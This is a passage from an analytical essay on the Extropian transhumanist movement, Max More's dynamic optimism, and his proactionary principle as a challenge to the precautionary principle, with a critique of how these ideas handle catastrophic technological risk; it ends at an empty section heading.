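# Extropian dynamic optimism and the proactionary principle as stances against precaution

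## Who were the Extropians, and what is the precautionary principle?

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that formed in Los Angeles from 1988 around the philosopher Max More. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and death. The Extropians were unusually confident about this and made optimism one of their stated principles. Most of them trusted free markets more than governments to deliver good technology. In 2004 More drafted the proactionary principle, a rule for decisions about new technology that puts the freedom to innovate first. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties and regulations and favours protective measures even while the science of a possible harm is unsettled.

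### The magazine, the institute and the list

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He then moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate, where he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*. The first issue came out in August or September 1988 in 50 copies, according to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*. Bell had coined the title word that year as an opposite to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, and capacity for growth". It is not a physical quantity, and in a later statement of the philosophy, The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, More called it "only a metaphor" for whatever helps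 people flourish.

The magazine had published 17 issues by 1996 and then moved to the web. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* includes articles by the computer scientist Hal Finney on electronic cash, Nick Szabo on "smart contracts", and Robin Hanson on betting markets as a way to reach an honest consensus. It also includes many on nanotechnology, life extension and copying minds into computers.

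Accounts differ on when the Extropy Institute, the movement's non-profit organisation, was founded. Its 2006 closing letter and a former board member in Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* both give 1990. More, writing in 1997, much nearer the event, gave 1992, as does Bostrom (2005) in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The later date is the better one, because the magazine announced the institute's launch only in its ninth issue, which fits an organisation that grew out of an existing readership.

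Between 1994 and 2001 the institute held five conferences, all in California. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists the keynote speakers: the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1994, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1995, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in 1997, More himself in 1999 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001. The meetings were small, and the 1997 conference drew 165 people.

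The mailing list, which started in 1991, mattered more. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who knew these circles well and co-founded the rival World Transhumanist Association in 1998, thought it was perhaps the institute's most important product, and recalled that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He also said that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were far ahead of anything in print. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a March cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. Thousands more subscribed over the following years. Most of them never met another Extropian in person, as Hughes (2002) observed in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, so the movement's views on a given danger are found largely in what its members wrote to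 one another online.

### Where the optimism came from

The economist Friedrich Hayek was one of three writers who did much to shape the Extropian outlook. He supplied the idea of spontaneous order, which arises from many independent choices without a central plan, as prices do in a market. More made it one of his principles and extended it from economics to technology and society at large. He told McClellan that complexity research also pointed towards a system that keeps reconfiguring itself, with nobody "in the middle" to set prices or allocate resources. Someone who thinks like this will doubt that any central authority can know enough to forbid a technology wisely.

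Julian Simon, also an economist, argued that human ingenuity is the resource that matters most, and that scares about population and raw materials rest on bad reasoning. He wrote for *Extropy* twice. More's 1997 draft, *Extropian Principles reading list*, included Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* among the ten books that newcomers should read first. The draft included nothing by Hayek, but after a subscriber asked for "at least one book by Hayek" in *Re: Extropian Principles reading list*, the next version added *The Constitution of Liberty*. The omission is weak evidence about Hayek's influence, since More had already written about him in the magazine. Simon offered a record of how past predictions of disaster had turned out.

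The third writer, F. M. Esfandiary, was an Iranian-American futurist who later changed his name to FM-2030. In the 1960s he was one of the first professors of future studies, at New York's New School for Social Research, and he gathered a circle of optimists called the UpWingers. His books *Optimism One* and *Up-Wingers* are on More's draft list, and he spoke at the 1995 conference. He influenced the Extropians' temperament more than their economic doctrine.

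Ayn Rand, the novelist of heroic individualism, also influenced the Extropians' politics. Hughes, a sociologist who wanted a transhumanism with a larger role for government, reports a 2002 survey in which 56 per cent of list members described themselves as libertarian or anarchist. By then More had moved away from this position, replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society" among his principles and denying that the philosophy was libertarian as such. Hughes found that the members had mostly not followed More.

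Hughes wrote that most Extropians thought the ecosystem was not really under threat and that, if it was, better technology was the only remedy. More himself accepted that the problem was real but rejected the usual kind of solution. He told McClellan that people who plan to live for centuries have every reason to look after the planet, and he proposed turning the air and the oceans into private property so that polluters would have to pay.

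### The end of the institute

The institute's last large project was the Vital Progress Summit, an online meeting held from 15 to 29 February 2004. Its organisers wanted to respond to *Beyond Therapy*, a report from President George W. Bush's bioethics council, and to oppose activists who were using the precautionary principle against biotechnology. The proactionary principle came out of that discussion.

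Two years later the institute closed. Natasha Vita-More, its president and More's wife, announced the decision on 3 May 2006 in a letter, *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More 2006). She wrote that the board had voted unanimously and regarded the mission as "essentially completed". But the former board member writing for the Lifeboat Foundation mentions "little financial support", and Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) treated the announcement as a formality after the fact. The completed mission and the lack of money may both be right as explanations, since an organisation can run short of money because others have taken up its ideas. Of the institute's work that should outlast it, Vita-More put the proactionary principle "first and foremost".

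### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which More wanted to replace, has no single wording. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More traces it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight", and follows it through North Sea conferences between 1984 and 1995. He finds three elements in every version: a possible harm to people or the environment, scientific uncertainty about cause and effect, and the claim that precautionary measures are nonetheless justified. The versions otherwise differ, and two of them cover most of the range.

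One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which put the idea into a global agreement for the first time. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The rule is modest, because a government can still delay for other reasons, such as expense.

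The other is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists agreed on at a conference in Racine, Wisconsin. They declared that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", precaution should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also said, as Rio had not, that the burden of proof should fall on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The proponent would then have to supply the evidence, and would lose if it was lacking. The convener explained in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that existing methods such as cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt, and left the victims of harmful ones with the difficult job of proving the harm.

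| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers the rule | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No condition |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |
| Who should act | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists, individuals |

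Rio is the standard example of the weak form and Wingspread of the strong form. Max More calls a version strong if it drops the condition that the harm be serious or irreversible, which is the first row of the table. But the third row, on who bears the burden of proof, matters more to the dispute between precaution and its critics. A rule that applies to small harms can still require the objector to prove them. If the innovator has to prove safety instead, ignorance about a technology's effects is enough to keep it off the market.

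More dates the Wingspread text to 1999, but the participants met on 23–25 January 1998, according to IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), and the convener's report is dated the following day. He also omits the word "fully", so that in his quotation precaution applies where causal links "are not established scientifically". The omission makes the principle look more extreme than it is, because a link with partial evidence is very different from a link with none. More recognizes that this difference matters a few paragraphs later, when he describes as "less drastic" the claim that precaution is justified when a causal relationship "has not been fully established", which is the claim the participants made.

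He then adds an "alternative formulation", without giving a source, under which society should permit no new technology until science has proved that it will cause no harm. Neither Rio nor Wingspread goes so far. The Wingspread participants addressed activities that already raise a threat, left open which measures should follow, and asked for a comparison of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Still, More did not invent the tendency to demand proof of harmlessness. According to the convener's report, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which nobody can do with certainty for any activity.

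### One drug, two rules

Suppose a company has a new heart drug that will save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe. The laboratory data contain a hint that it may damage the liver. If it does, it will kill 10,000 more people than it saves before doctors trace the cause. Two more years of trials would determine whether the drug is safe.

Waiting has an opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not taking an option. Here it is the 2,000 people whom a safe drug would have saved during those two years. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. The usual way to weigh such a loss against the danger is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the chance of liver damage is 5 per cent, the expected value of immediate approval is 0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 10,000, a gain of 1,400 lives compared with waiting. If the chance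 is 20 per cent, the result is a loss of 400 lives, and the two options are equal when the chance is one in six.

With a reliable probability, the regulator can decide the case by arithmetic, and the choice of principle matters less. It matters more when the experts cannot say whether the chance is 5 per cent or 20. Under the strong precautionary principle, the company has to show that the drug is safe. It can't yet, so the drug stays off the market. Under the proactionary principle, the regulator has to show that the danger justifies a delay. It can't either, so the drug goes on sale. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on who had to produce it. Rio's weak form is less decisive. It would stop the regulator from ignoring the hint just because it is uncertain, but close monitoring of early patients might be enough. Drug regulators in most countries already put the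 burden on the manufacturer, which is one reason why Extropians, who hoped to live for centuries, took such an interest in the question.

A bad drug is a recoverable mistake. Doctors notice the deaths, the company withdraws the product, and the next trial is better designed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and if it happens, nobody will be able to learn from the error. Both tools in the example also work less well for such risks. A tiny probability can dominate an expected-value sum when the loss is everyone, and there are no past cases to use as evidence for something that can happen only once. Some Extropians thought that superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, was on its way and that its stakes were this high. Their 2001 conference included a panel on "Ensuring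 Friendly Super-Intelligence".

In its own description of that conference, the institute dismissed opponents' "messages of doom" as anything from innocently mistaken to "ethically abhorrent", but granted that artificial intelligence, bioengineering and nanotechnology "do have dangers". Observers were similarly divided. Hughes wrote that when catastrophe came up on the list, members "generally waved off" the danger as easy to remedy or justified by the rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) objected on the list itself, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. He was a member of that 2001 panel and had made the dangers of superintelligence his subject, so he was himself a counterexample, though one man's views can't show what the other subscribers thought.

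A person can favour progress and still take catastrophe seriously. They can count a technology's benefits in full, demand good evidence from its critics, and stop when they provide it. But a movement might instead treat worry as a character flaw and demand proof that nobody could supply before the disaster. The question is whether the Extropians' optimism, and later More's proactionary principle, merely favoured progress or made catastrophe hard to consider at all.

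## Is dynamic optimism a forecast or an attitude?

Max More presented dynamic optimism as an attitude, a habit of looking for opportunities and acting on them, and he also believed that the attitude fitted the facts. A person can adopt an attitude because it makes life go better, but a forecast is worth believing only if the evidence supports it. How seriously a dynamic optimist can take the possibility of catastrophe depends on whether More meant an attitude or a forecast. Someone with an optimistic attitude can still think that a technology will probably kill people and work to prevent it, while someone who forecasts that things will go well has already judged the warnings to be wrong.

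Max More first published on dynamic optimism in *Extropy* in 1990. In *PHIL/PSYCH* (1997), he told the Extropians' mailing list that he had completely rewritten the essay the year before. In *Dynamický optimismus* (1998), a Czech translation apparently made from the first version, More defines dynamic optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude towards individual and collective possibilities. In the rewritten essay, he calls it "an active, empowering, constructive attitude" that helps people succeed because they look for opportunities and use them. This version is narrower. The word "collective" is gone, and nearly all the examples concern jobs, exercise, money and dating. The Extropians nevertheless continued to apply the idea to the future of humanity.

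The rewritten essay opens in the mid-1980s at More's Oxford college, where a student at a meeting wanted to condemn companies that invested in South Africa. More concluded that such students cared little what they were protesting about and had adopted protest "as an approach to life". He was explaining the objection by the student's temperament without answering it, and apartheid was unjust whatever the student's motives. But More also criticized passive optimists, who trust that all will be well without any effort, and thought them no better than the protesters.

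### The twelve characteristics

Max More describes the dynamic optimist through twelve characteristics. Five concern how a person interprets experience, and seven concern how that person influences events. He does not regard the division as strict, because interpreting events hopefully tends to lead to action, and action strengthens the habit.

| Group | Characteristic | What the dynamic optimist does |
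|---|---|---|
| Interpreting experience | Selective focus | Dwells on what is enjoyable and constructive |
| | Refraining from complaining | Mentions troubles only to help others or find solutions |
| | Questioning limits | Doubts limits that nobody has shown to be real |
| | Sense of abundance | Sees many options, and is for things rather than against them |
| | Humour | Laughs at dogma and at their own faults |
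| Influencing outcomes | Rationality | Fits beliefs to the evidence |
| | Self-improvement | Treats the self as unfinished |
| | Experiment | Tries new methods and takes calculated risks |
| | Self-confidence | Trusts their general ability to learn and cope |
| | Self-worth | Believes they deserve success and happiness |
| | Personal responsibility | Acts, instead of waiting for others to act |
| | Choice of environment | Seeks out supportive people and situations |

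More thinks nobody can avoid selective focus. Reality is too large to take in all at once, so everyone attends to part of it, and the optimist picks the part that encourages activity. One person admires a well-cut suit while another sees only a tiny hole in the jacket. More adds that this does not mean "avoiding warning signals" or denying unpleasant facts. An optimist whose back hurts during a film will enjoy the film and get the back treated later.

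More accepts that the laws of physics rule some things out, such as running faster than light. Outside physics, he thinks, people have proved very few goals impossible, and the optimist challenges any supposed limit that lacks a "convincing demonstration of impossibility". His examples range from making a fortune to living past 120, and he is most suspicious when people call a limit natural or sacred. This already puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts a limit, and the optimist carries on until they meet it. The rule does little harm to someone wondering whether to start a business, but it works much less well for claims that something cannot be done safely, because few such claims can be proved in advance.

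For More, rationality means matching belief to the strength of the evidence and not adopting unsupported beliefs, however attractive. He explicitly excludes wishful optimism from dynamic optimism. By this standard, a person with good evidence of a coming disaster has to believe it is coming, and More nowhere says that another characteristic of dynamic optimism may override the rule.

An experimental attitude involves tolerating risk, by which More means taking calculated risks for expected benefits. He points out that when something needs improving, failing to experiment is also risky. He quotes Thomas Watson of IBM, who advised people to double their failure rate. The advice assumes that people can try again after failing.

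The last of the twelve is that optimists are drawn to people who inspire and support them and avoid those who drain them. More recognises that hearing only agreement distorts one's view of the world, so he wants critics in the circle too, provided they are constructive. He later advises testing ideas among people "of similar commitment", because groups fundamentally opposed to one's goals are "neither encouraging nor enlightening". People in such a circle will probably notice a bad method, but they are less likely to notice a bad goal, because those who think the goal is a mistake have been left out.

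More admits that no sharp line separates dynamic from passive optimism, and he suggests regularly checking whether you have stopped looking for ways to improve, always consult the same sources, or have begun to wait for someone else to act. These checks are good for detecting laziness and dogma, but an energetic, curious person who badly underestimates a particular risk could pass nearly all of them.

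### From dynamic to practical optimism

Optimism also had its own clause in the Extropian Principles, More's successive statements of the movement's values. In the 1995 version, he titled the clause "Dynamic Optimism" and summarised it as fuelling action with positive expectations while avoiding both blind faith and "stagnant pessimism". In the fuller text, he told Extropians to acknowledge problems but not to let them dominate their thinking. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, kept most of this and renamed the clause "Practical Optimism".

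The new name came out of a mailing-list discussion in which a subscriber reported that some people disliked the word "dynamic". More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, replied on 12 September that he had met many who liked it, but he conceded that it reminded some of "dynamic tension", the bodybuilding method of Charles Atlas. He rejected "active" because it contrasts with "passive" without suggesting rationality. He thought "practical" implied an optimism that was both active and critical, and it had no New Age overtones. His reasons were all about connotation, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the idea itself.

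Some of the rewording did change the meaning, however, by making the clause more cautious. In 1995 More wrote that attaining our goals "requires only" self-belief, hard work and a willingness to revise our strategies. In 1998 he deleted "only", which changed these from a guarantee of success into requirements for it. He also changed the claim that Extropians "project continuing progress" to say that they "project and encourage" it, and added the sentence "Practical optimism means critical optimism." But he kept the word "project" and the statement that cures for many ancient human ailments require "only that we take charge".

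More's projection of continuing progress is a forecast, and he supported it with trends: scientific learning was accelerating, living standards were rising, and more researchers were working on ageing, computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology than in all of previous history. In 1995 he had added that some Extropians expected a Singularity, a time of such rapid change that nobody could accurately foresee life beyond it. This was hard to reconcile with a projection of continuing progress, since people who cannot foresee life after the Singularity cannot know that it will be good. The Singularity does not appear in the 1998 clause.

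### What the optimist is claiming

Near the start of the essay, More says that expecting life to get better is a purely factual belief, either right or wrong, and that optimists "go beyond" such beliefs. This makes optimism a forecast with an attitude added. Two sentences later he says that optimism consists of "personal commitments to certain modes of thinking and behaving", not "detached estimates of the objective probability" of good and bad events, which makes it an attitude alone. Yet just before both passages, he tells readers who call themselves realists that, given the nature of the world, "to be realistic we must normally be optimistic". That can only be true if things usually turn out well, or at least if the world usually rewards effort.

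Someone who holds all three positions can use each to shield the others from criticism. Suppose an Extropian says that nanotechnology will make everyone rich and healthy, and a sceptic asks how likely that is. If the Extropian answers that optimism is a way of living and involves no probabilities, the sceptic loses the argument without learning anything about nanotechnology. And if the Extropian was only describing a way of living, the claim gives nobody else a reason to expect wealth and health. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, but More does not explain how to recognise one.

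John Danaher, a philosopher at NUI Galway, has taken this kind of view apart more carefully than More did. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, treats optimism as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time, and he names More among those who are radically optimistic about the future. An optimist in his sense holds that the good prevails over the bad, or will. A techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in this. The case for techno-optimism then needs four premises:

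- a facts premise, about how things are or will be;
- a values premise, about the criteria for judging them;
- an evaluation premise, that by those criteria the good prevails;
- a technology premise, that technology helps to bring this about.

More's clause contains all four premises without separating them. The number of researchers is a fact, while the claim that long life, intelligence and freedom are worth having is a value judgment. Calling a change "progress" both describes it and approves of it. Separating the premises makes it easier to see that the number of researchers establishes little, since more people working in biotechnology means more possible cures but also more people who know how to make something harmful.

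Danaher's scheme also shows that a warning of catastrophe is usually a disagreement about facts, which no attitude to life can settle. Someone who fears that an advanced technology will get out of control usually shares the Extropians' values, at least to the extent of wanting people to survive. Someone who thinks that a life of 150 years would be boring, however, can accept every Extropian forecast about medicine and still reject the optimism, because they disagree about values. Nick Bostrom, whom More thanked for comments on the 1998 Principles, kept values and forecasts separate. He wanted people to have the chance of much longer and healthier lives, but he wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", since people could also misuse what technology makes possible.

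Danaher distinguishes optimists who think that the good will certainly prevail from those who think it probable or merely possible. Max More argues at length against certainty, so he does not belong in the first group. "We project continuing progress" seems to mean that progress is probable, while the assurance that people can improve their lives through their own efforts means only that it is possible. The evidence for the weaker claim is excellent. The stronger one faces what Danaher considers the most serious objection to techno-optimism, that nobody can confidently predict technology more than a few years ahead. He cites Michael Keary, who found that climate modellers assume smooth technological growth although past innovation came in bursts and often by luck. More's projection from accelerating trends has the same weakness.

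Danaher's optimist also differs from More's. More mostly talks about improvement, whereas Danaher argues that improvement is not enough, because a bad world can get slightly better and remain bad. Conditions can also improve for two centuries and then end in a disaster that outweighs all the gains, and a person who looked only at the trend would have been right until then.

### The evidence from psychology

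More believed that science had shown the value of optimism, relying above all on the work of Martin Seligman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Seligman studied explanatory style, which is how a person habitually explains good and bad events. His questionnaire asks people to imagine twelve events, such as a date that goes badly, name the likely cause of each, and rate how personal, lasting and general that cause is. Optimists tend to attribute failures to passing circumstances and successes to something permanent in themselves.

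The main study took place at the insurer Metropolitan Life. Selling life insurance is discouraging because about nine out of ten prospects refuse. According to Seligman's book *Learned Optimism*, 15,000 applicants took the questionnaire in early 1985. The company hired 1,000 of them on its usual aptitude test, without regard to their optimism, and half were optimists and half pessimists. It also hired 129 people who had narrowly failed the aptitude test but scored in the more optimistic half. Among the 1,000, the optimists outsold the pessimists by 8 per cent in the first year and 31 per cent in the second. The 129 outsold the same pessimists by 21 per cent and then 57 per cent.

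Max More reports these figures correctly, in almost exactly Seligman's words. (Seligman was less exact in Annenberg Learner's *Interview Excerpt*, where he says that the 129 "outsold everyone". In his book, they sold at least as much as the other optimists.) But More leaves out a result from an earlier study of 104 new agents. The more optimistic half sold 20 per cent more than the rest, while the half with better aptitude scores sold 37 per cent more. Optimism, unlike the aptitude test, predicted who would quit.

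The study is good evidence that an optimistic explanatory style helps people sell insurance. Seligman had expected persistence to matter more as agents faced more refusals, and the growing gap fits that. He measured optimism before the agents started selling, so their later sales cannot have caused it. But the study did not assign optimism at random, so some other trait may account for part of the difference.

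It is weaker evidence for More's version of optimism, because the questionnaire does not measure his twelve characteristics or people's expectations of the future. The two versions also conflict on one point, because More's optimist takes personal responsibility, while Seligman's tends to blame circumstances when things go wrong. More reports that the cadets who dropped out of West Point were those who "blamed bad events on themselves".

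He makes similar claims for students, sports teams and presidential candidates. In a study of nomination speeches from 1948 to 1984, the more pessimistic candidate lost nine of the ten elections. One of the losers was Adlai Stevenson, who warned in 1952 that the ordeal of the twentieth century was far from over. His defeat shows that voters disliked the message but has no bearing on whether he was right.

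The medical evidence has held up worst. More cites an experiment in which Madelon Visintainer implanted tumour cells in rats and gave some of them electric shocks. Seligman reports that 70 per cent of the rats that could switch the shock off rejected the tumour, against 27 per cent of those that could not and half of those that received no shocks. But the first group had actual control, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of hopeful belief. More also cites a British study of women with breast cancer, in which those who met the disease with a fighting spirit were more likely to survive, but its sample of 69 was very small. In a 1999 *Lancet* study of 578 women with early breast cancer, Maggie Watson and colleagues found no survival benefit from fighting spirit, although women who felt very helpless did somewhat worse.

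Optimism may still be associated with a longer life in general. Scientific American reported on a Dutch study that found, nine years after a survey, that death rates were 63 per cent lower among optimistic men than among pessimistic ones, and 35 per cent lower among optimistic women. The researchers adjusted for smoking, diet, weight, exercise and alcohol. But healthy people have more reason to be optimistic, and a study of this kind cannot fully rule out that explanation.

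Seligman also discusses findings that More does not mention, and they count against the claim that realists should normally be optimists. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people to judge how much control they had over a light. For some, it came on whenever they pressed a button, and for others it came on regardless of what they did. Depressed people judged accurately in both cases. The others judged accurately when they had control, but thought they had a great deal of it when they had none. Seligman concluded that optimists on average distort reality in their own favour, though a minority of them are realists. The finding about depressed people is now doubtful, because a larger test by Amelia Dev and colleagues in 2022 found no link between depressive symptoms and accuracy. But that result does not show that optimists are accurate, so it does not support More's treatment of optimism as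 a form of realism.

### When optimism helps make itself true

The insurance agents show how a hopeful belief can bring about what it predicts. Suppose each call has a one in ten chance of leading to an appointment. A pessimist who gives up after three calls has a 27 per cent chance of at least one appointment. An optimist who makes ten calls has a 65 per cent chance, which rises to 88 per cent after twenty. The odds on each call stay the same, but optimism increases the number of calls. That is enough because a refusal takes only a few minutes, the agent learns the result at once, and one success makes up for many failures.

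The same arithmetic counts against persistence when failure would be disastrous. Seligman gives the example of a pilot deciding whether to de-ice the plane one more time. If each flight without de-icing had a one in ten chance of crashing, a pilot who skipped it for ten flights would have a 65 per cent chance of a crash. Seligman's guideline is to ask how serious the consequences of failure would be, and if they would be severe, "optimism is the wrong strategy". He also advises against optimism when the goal is "to plan for a risky and uncertain future". More took his best evidence from Seligman but left out this restriction, which applies to the technologies that worried the Extropians' critics.

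Other outcomes do not depend on anyone's confidence. If a heart drug may damage the liver, optimism can help the company's scientists persist through two more years of trials, and may help them find a safer version if the first one fails. But it cannot change how the existing drug affects the liver, and it is not evidence about that effect. The scientists could have excellent reasons to be hopeful people and still have no reason to think the drug is safe.

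Danaher tries to extend the self-fulfilling kind of optimism from individuals to humanity. His argument, which builds on work by the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, has four steps. It is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together. If they believe that they can succeed, they are more likely to do what is needed. They should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it. Danaher calls this a modest view, and it is close to More's most careful statements.

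The argument depends mostly on the third step. Danaher supports it with research on people's beliefs about their own goals, romantic partners and illnesses, where the person who holds the belief is also the one who acts. In collective action, one person's belief in a good outcome does little to move everyone else, and some people who are confident that humanity will cope may leave the work to others. Danaher sees part of this problem and makes his optimism conditional on institutions that select beneficial ideas over harmful ones. Even where the step holds, it shows only that the belief raises the chance of success. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a dangerous project also needs to know how large that chance is, since one that doubles from 2 to 4 per cent is still poor.

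### Does the safeguard work?

More could reply that he had already dealt with danger when he said that selective focus does not mean ignoring warning signals. The reply works in the case he describes, because a sore back is obvious to the person who has it, a doctor can treat it, and brooding about it during the film would achieve nothing. Many technological problems are like this, and an optimist who hears of a faulty valve and goes off to fix it is doing exactly what More recommends.

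The safeguard is weaker when signs of trouble are faint or the right response is to stop. More wants optimists to think about what is going wrong only as far as doing so helps them "move ahead". Learning that a project is too dangerous to continue does not obviously help anyone move ahead with it. More could count abandoning it as a kind of progress, and his rule of rationality might require him to. But he also wants optimists to restate whatever they oppose in positive terms, so someone against government would claim to be for liberty. Someone who thinks nobody should build a certain machine can say they are for safety, but that leaves out their claim that it shouldn't be built.

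Habits of attention affect estimates as well as moods. Seligman describes tests in which people get twenty answers right and twenty wrong and later try to remember how they did. He says people who are not depressed may recall twenty-eight right and twelve wrong. If optimists dwell on successes, they will have more successes in mind when they judge a risk, even if they have not denied any unpleasant facts. More's advice to consult varied sources would help with this. So would his regular sessions for reviewing goals, if the optimist used them to look at all the evidence before focusing on the positive again.

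More also tells his readers to keep events in proportion and avoid "catastrophizing". His examples are a woman who shouts that a mechanic is ruining her life because her car will be two hours late, and an employee horrified by a small mistake in a printed report. He is surely right that people exaggerate in cases like these. But he gives no example of someone who takes a real catastrophe for a minor setback, and the twelve characteristics include no way for the optimist to notice that mistake.

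## What do the Extropian Principles say about dangerous technology?

None of the three versions of the Extropian Principles discussed here has a section on dangerous technology, so Max More's position has to be pieced together from sentences scattered across several principles. He wrote about technology, risk and the use of force in principles other than the one on optimism, and he changed some of these passages considerably over the years. One copy of version 2.6 has a 1995 copyright notice, but More dated it January 1996 when he posted it to the mailing list in July 1996. He completed *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* in autumn 1998. Version 3.11 dates from September 2003, and The Rational Argumentator republished it a year later.

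| | 2.6 (1995) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social order | Spontaneous Order, embodied in the free market | Open Society | Open Society |
| Predictions of ecological disaster | Hallucinations | No mention | No mention |
| Singularity | Some Extropians expect it | No mention | No mention |
| Cautious development of powerful technologies | In favour | In favour | "Makes sense" |
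| Unintended consequences | No mention | A risk of changing complex systems | Same as 3.0 |
| Coercion for the good of the whole | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable "outside the realm of self-protection" |
| Artificial intelligence | Among the beneficial technologies | Among the beneficial technologies | Absent from the list |

### Changes of tone and changes of substance

In version 2.6 of the Principles, More opposed an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe" and tries to "strangle our continued evolution". The Ottawa Citizen (1995) also reported his view that activists exaggerated visions of doom for their own purposes. By choosing the word "hallucinates", More dismissed the predictions as delusions instead of treating them as mistakes that better evidence could correct.

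More deleted the insulting sentence in 1998 but kept his forecast that a good economic system prevents "any need for a brake on growth and progress". Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, still portrays the environmental movement as a culture pervaded by a "pessimistic assumption of scarcity and limits", though the same answer describes living wilderness as highly valuable. When More removed the reference to the Singularity, he also removed the only admission that Extropians themselves might be unable to foresee where technology was leading.

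These deletions may have been mostly about tone. When More announced the first draft of 3.0, he said he wanted to "slightly tone down the style so that it feels more sober". Some members disliked the change. Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, wrote that she had been chanting the old principles for years and found the new ones "less dynamic" and too politically correct. Nearly all her complaints were about wording, such as the change from "shunning" blind faith to optimism "in place of" it.

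Replacing Spontaneous Order changed the substance of the Principles. In version 2.6, More had said that the free market embodied that principle, and had looked forward to a society that had evolved beyond democracy as well as feudalism. He had been thinking of replacing the principle since 1996, when he planned to call its successor "Self-Ownership". In October 1998 he explained that he still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but no longer wanted to make them essential. One subscriber had proposed an economy without money, and More wanted the Principles to be compatible with it, provided that people stayed free to experiment. He ruled out only centralised, authoritarian systems.

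Version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles made some room for regulation. In it, More describes law and government as "means to happiness and progress" and says Extropians favour whichever laws best maintain an open and progressing society. A member who became convinced that some technology threatened everyone could argue for a law on those grounds, which would have been much harder to do from version 2.6.

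More originally proposed spontaneous order as an answer to the dangers of power. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) reasoned that because transhumanists want powerful technologies and will cause enormous social changes, they are "obligated to think about appropriate constraints" on how they pursue their goals. Spontaneous order does constrain reformers who want to impose a plan on everybody, but it does little to restrain an inventor whose product might get out of control, because the inventor is not imposing a plan and market prices reflect a danger only if somebody has to pay for it.

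### Caution, but no cringing

All three versions endorse "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". In the same sentence More adds that Extropians will "neither stifle evolutionary advancement nor cringe before the unfamiliar", and he then condemns timidity and recommends "surging ahead". Caution and speed are compatible, since a team can work quickly and still test everything. But More never explains what care consists of. He does not mention any test that a technology should pass, any result that should halt the work, or anyone who should decide. An engineer who asks for another year of trials might be careful or timid, and the clause doesn't help a reader tell which. In 3.0 More added that Extropians "steer carefully between complacence and recklessness", which has the same problem.

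More's 1998 revision of the principles was supposed to sound more sober, but it was not more cautious throughout. He changed "we welcome change" to "we welcome constructive change" and added that Extropians do not pursue technology for its own sake. However, he also replaced changes "that we can use to" expand our opportunities with changes "that will" expand them. This turned a statement that left the outcome to people's choices into a prediction.

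In version 3.0, More uses the word "danger" only when discussing control of other people, suppression of ideas and concentration of coercive power, which shows that these worried him most. The prologue he added in 2003 refers to "unprecedented opportunities, challenges, and dangers" but does not name any of the dangers.

The best argument for caution in the Principles is about society. In version 3.0, More warned that "alterations to complex systems bring unintended consequences", and he wanted Extropians to be "radical in intent but cautious in approach". He was arguing against central planning, and concluded that people should improve institutions one at a time and voluntarily. He did not apply the warning to technology, although in version 2.6 he had listed ecosystems, biological evolution and the brain as spontaneous orders, alongside the market. If no group of experts understands an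 economy well enough to redesign it, the designers of a new organism should not assume they understand the ecosystem it will enter.

More could reply that experts should not redesign anything wholesale, and that many people should try different things at once. He calls this "social parallel processing", and it is a good way to learn as long as the failures stay small and separate. If a hundred towns each try a different way of running schools, a few will do badly and the others can avoid their mistakes. But suppose a hundred laboratories each work on a germ that has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and killing everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one germ escapes is 63 per cent, and each extra laboratory raises it.

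### Who consents to the risk?

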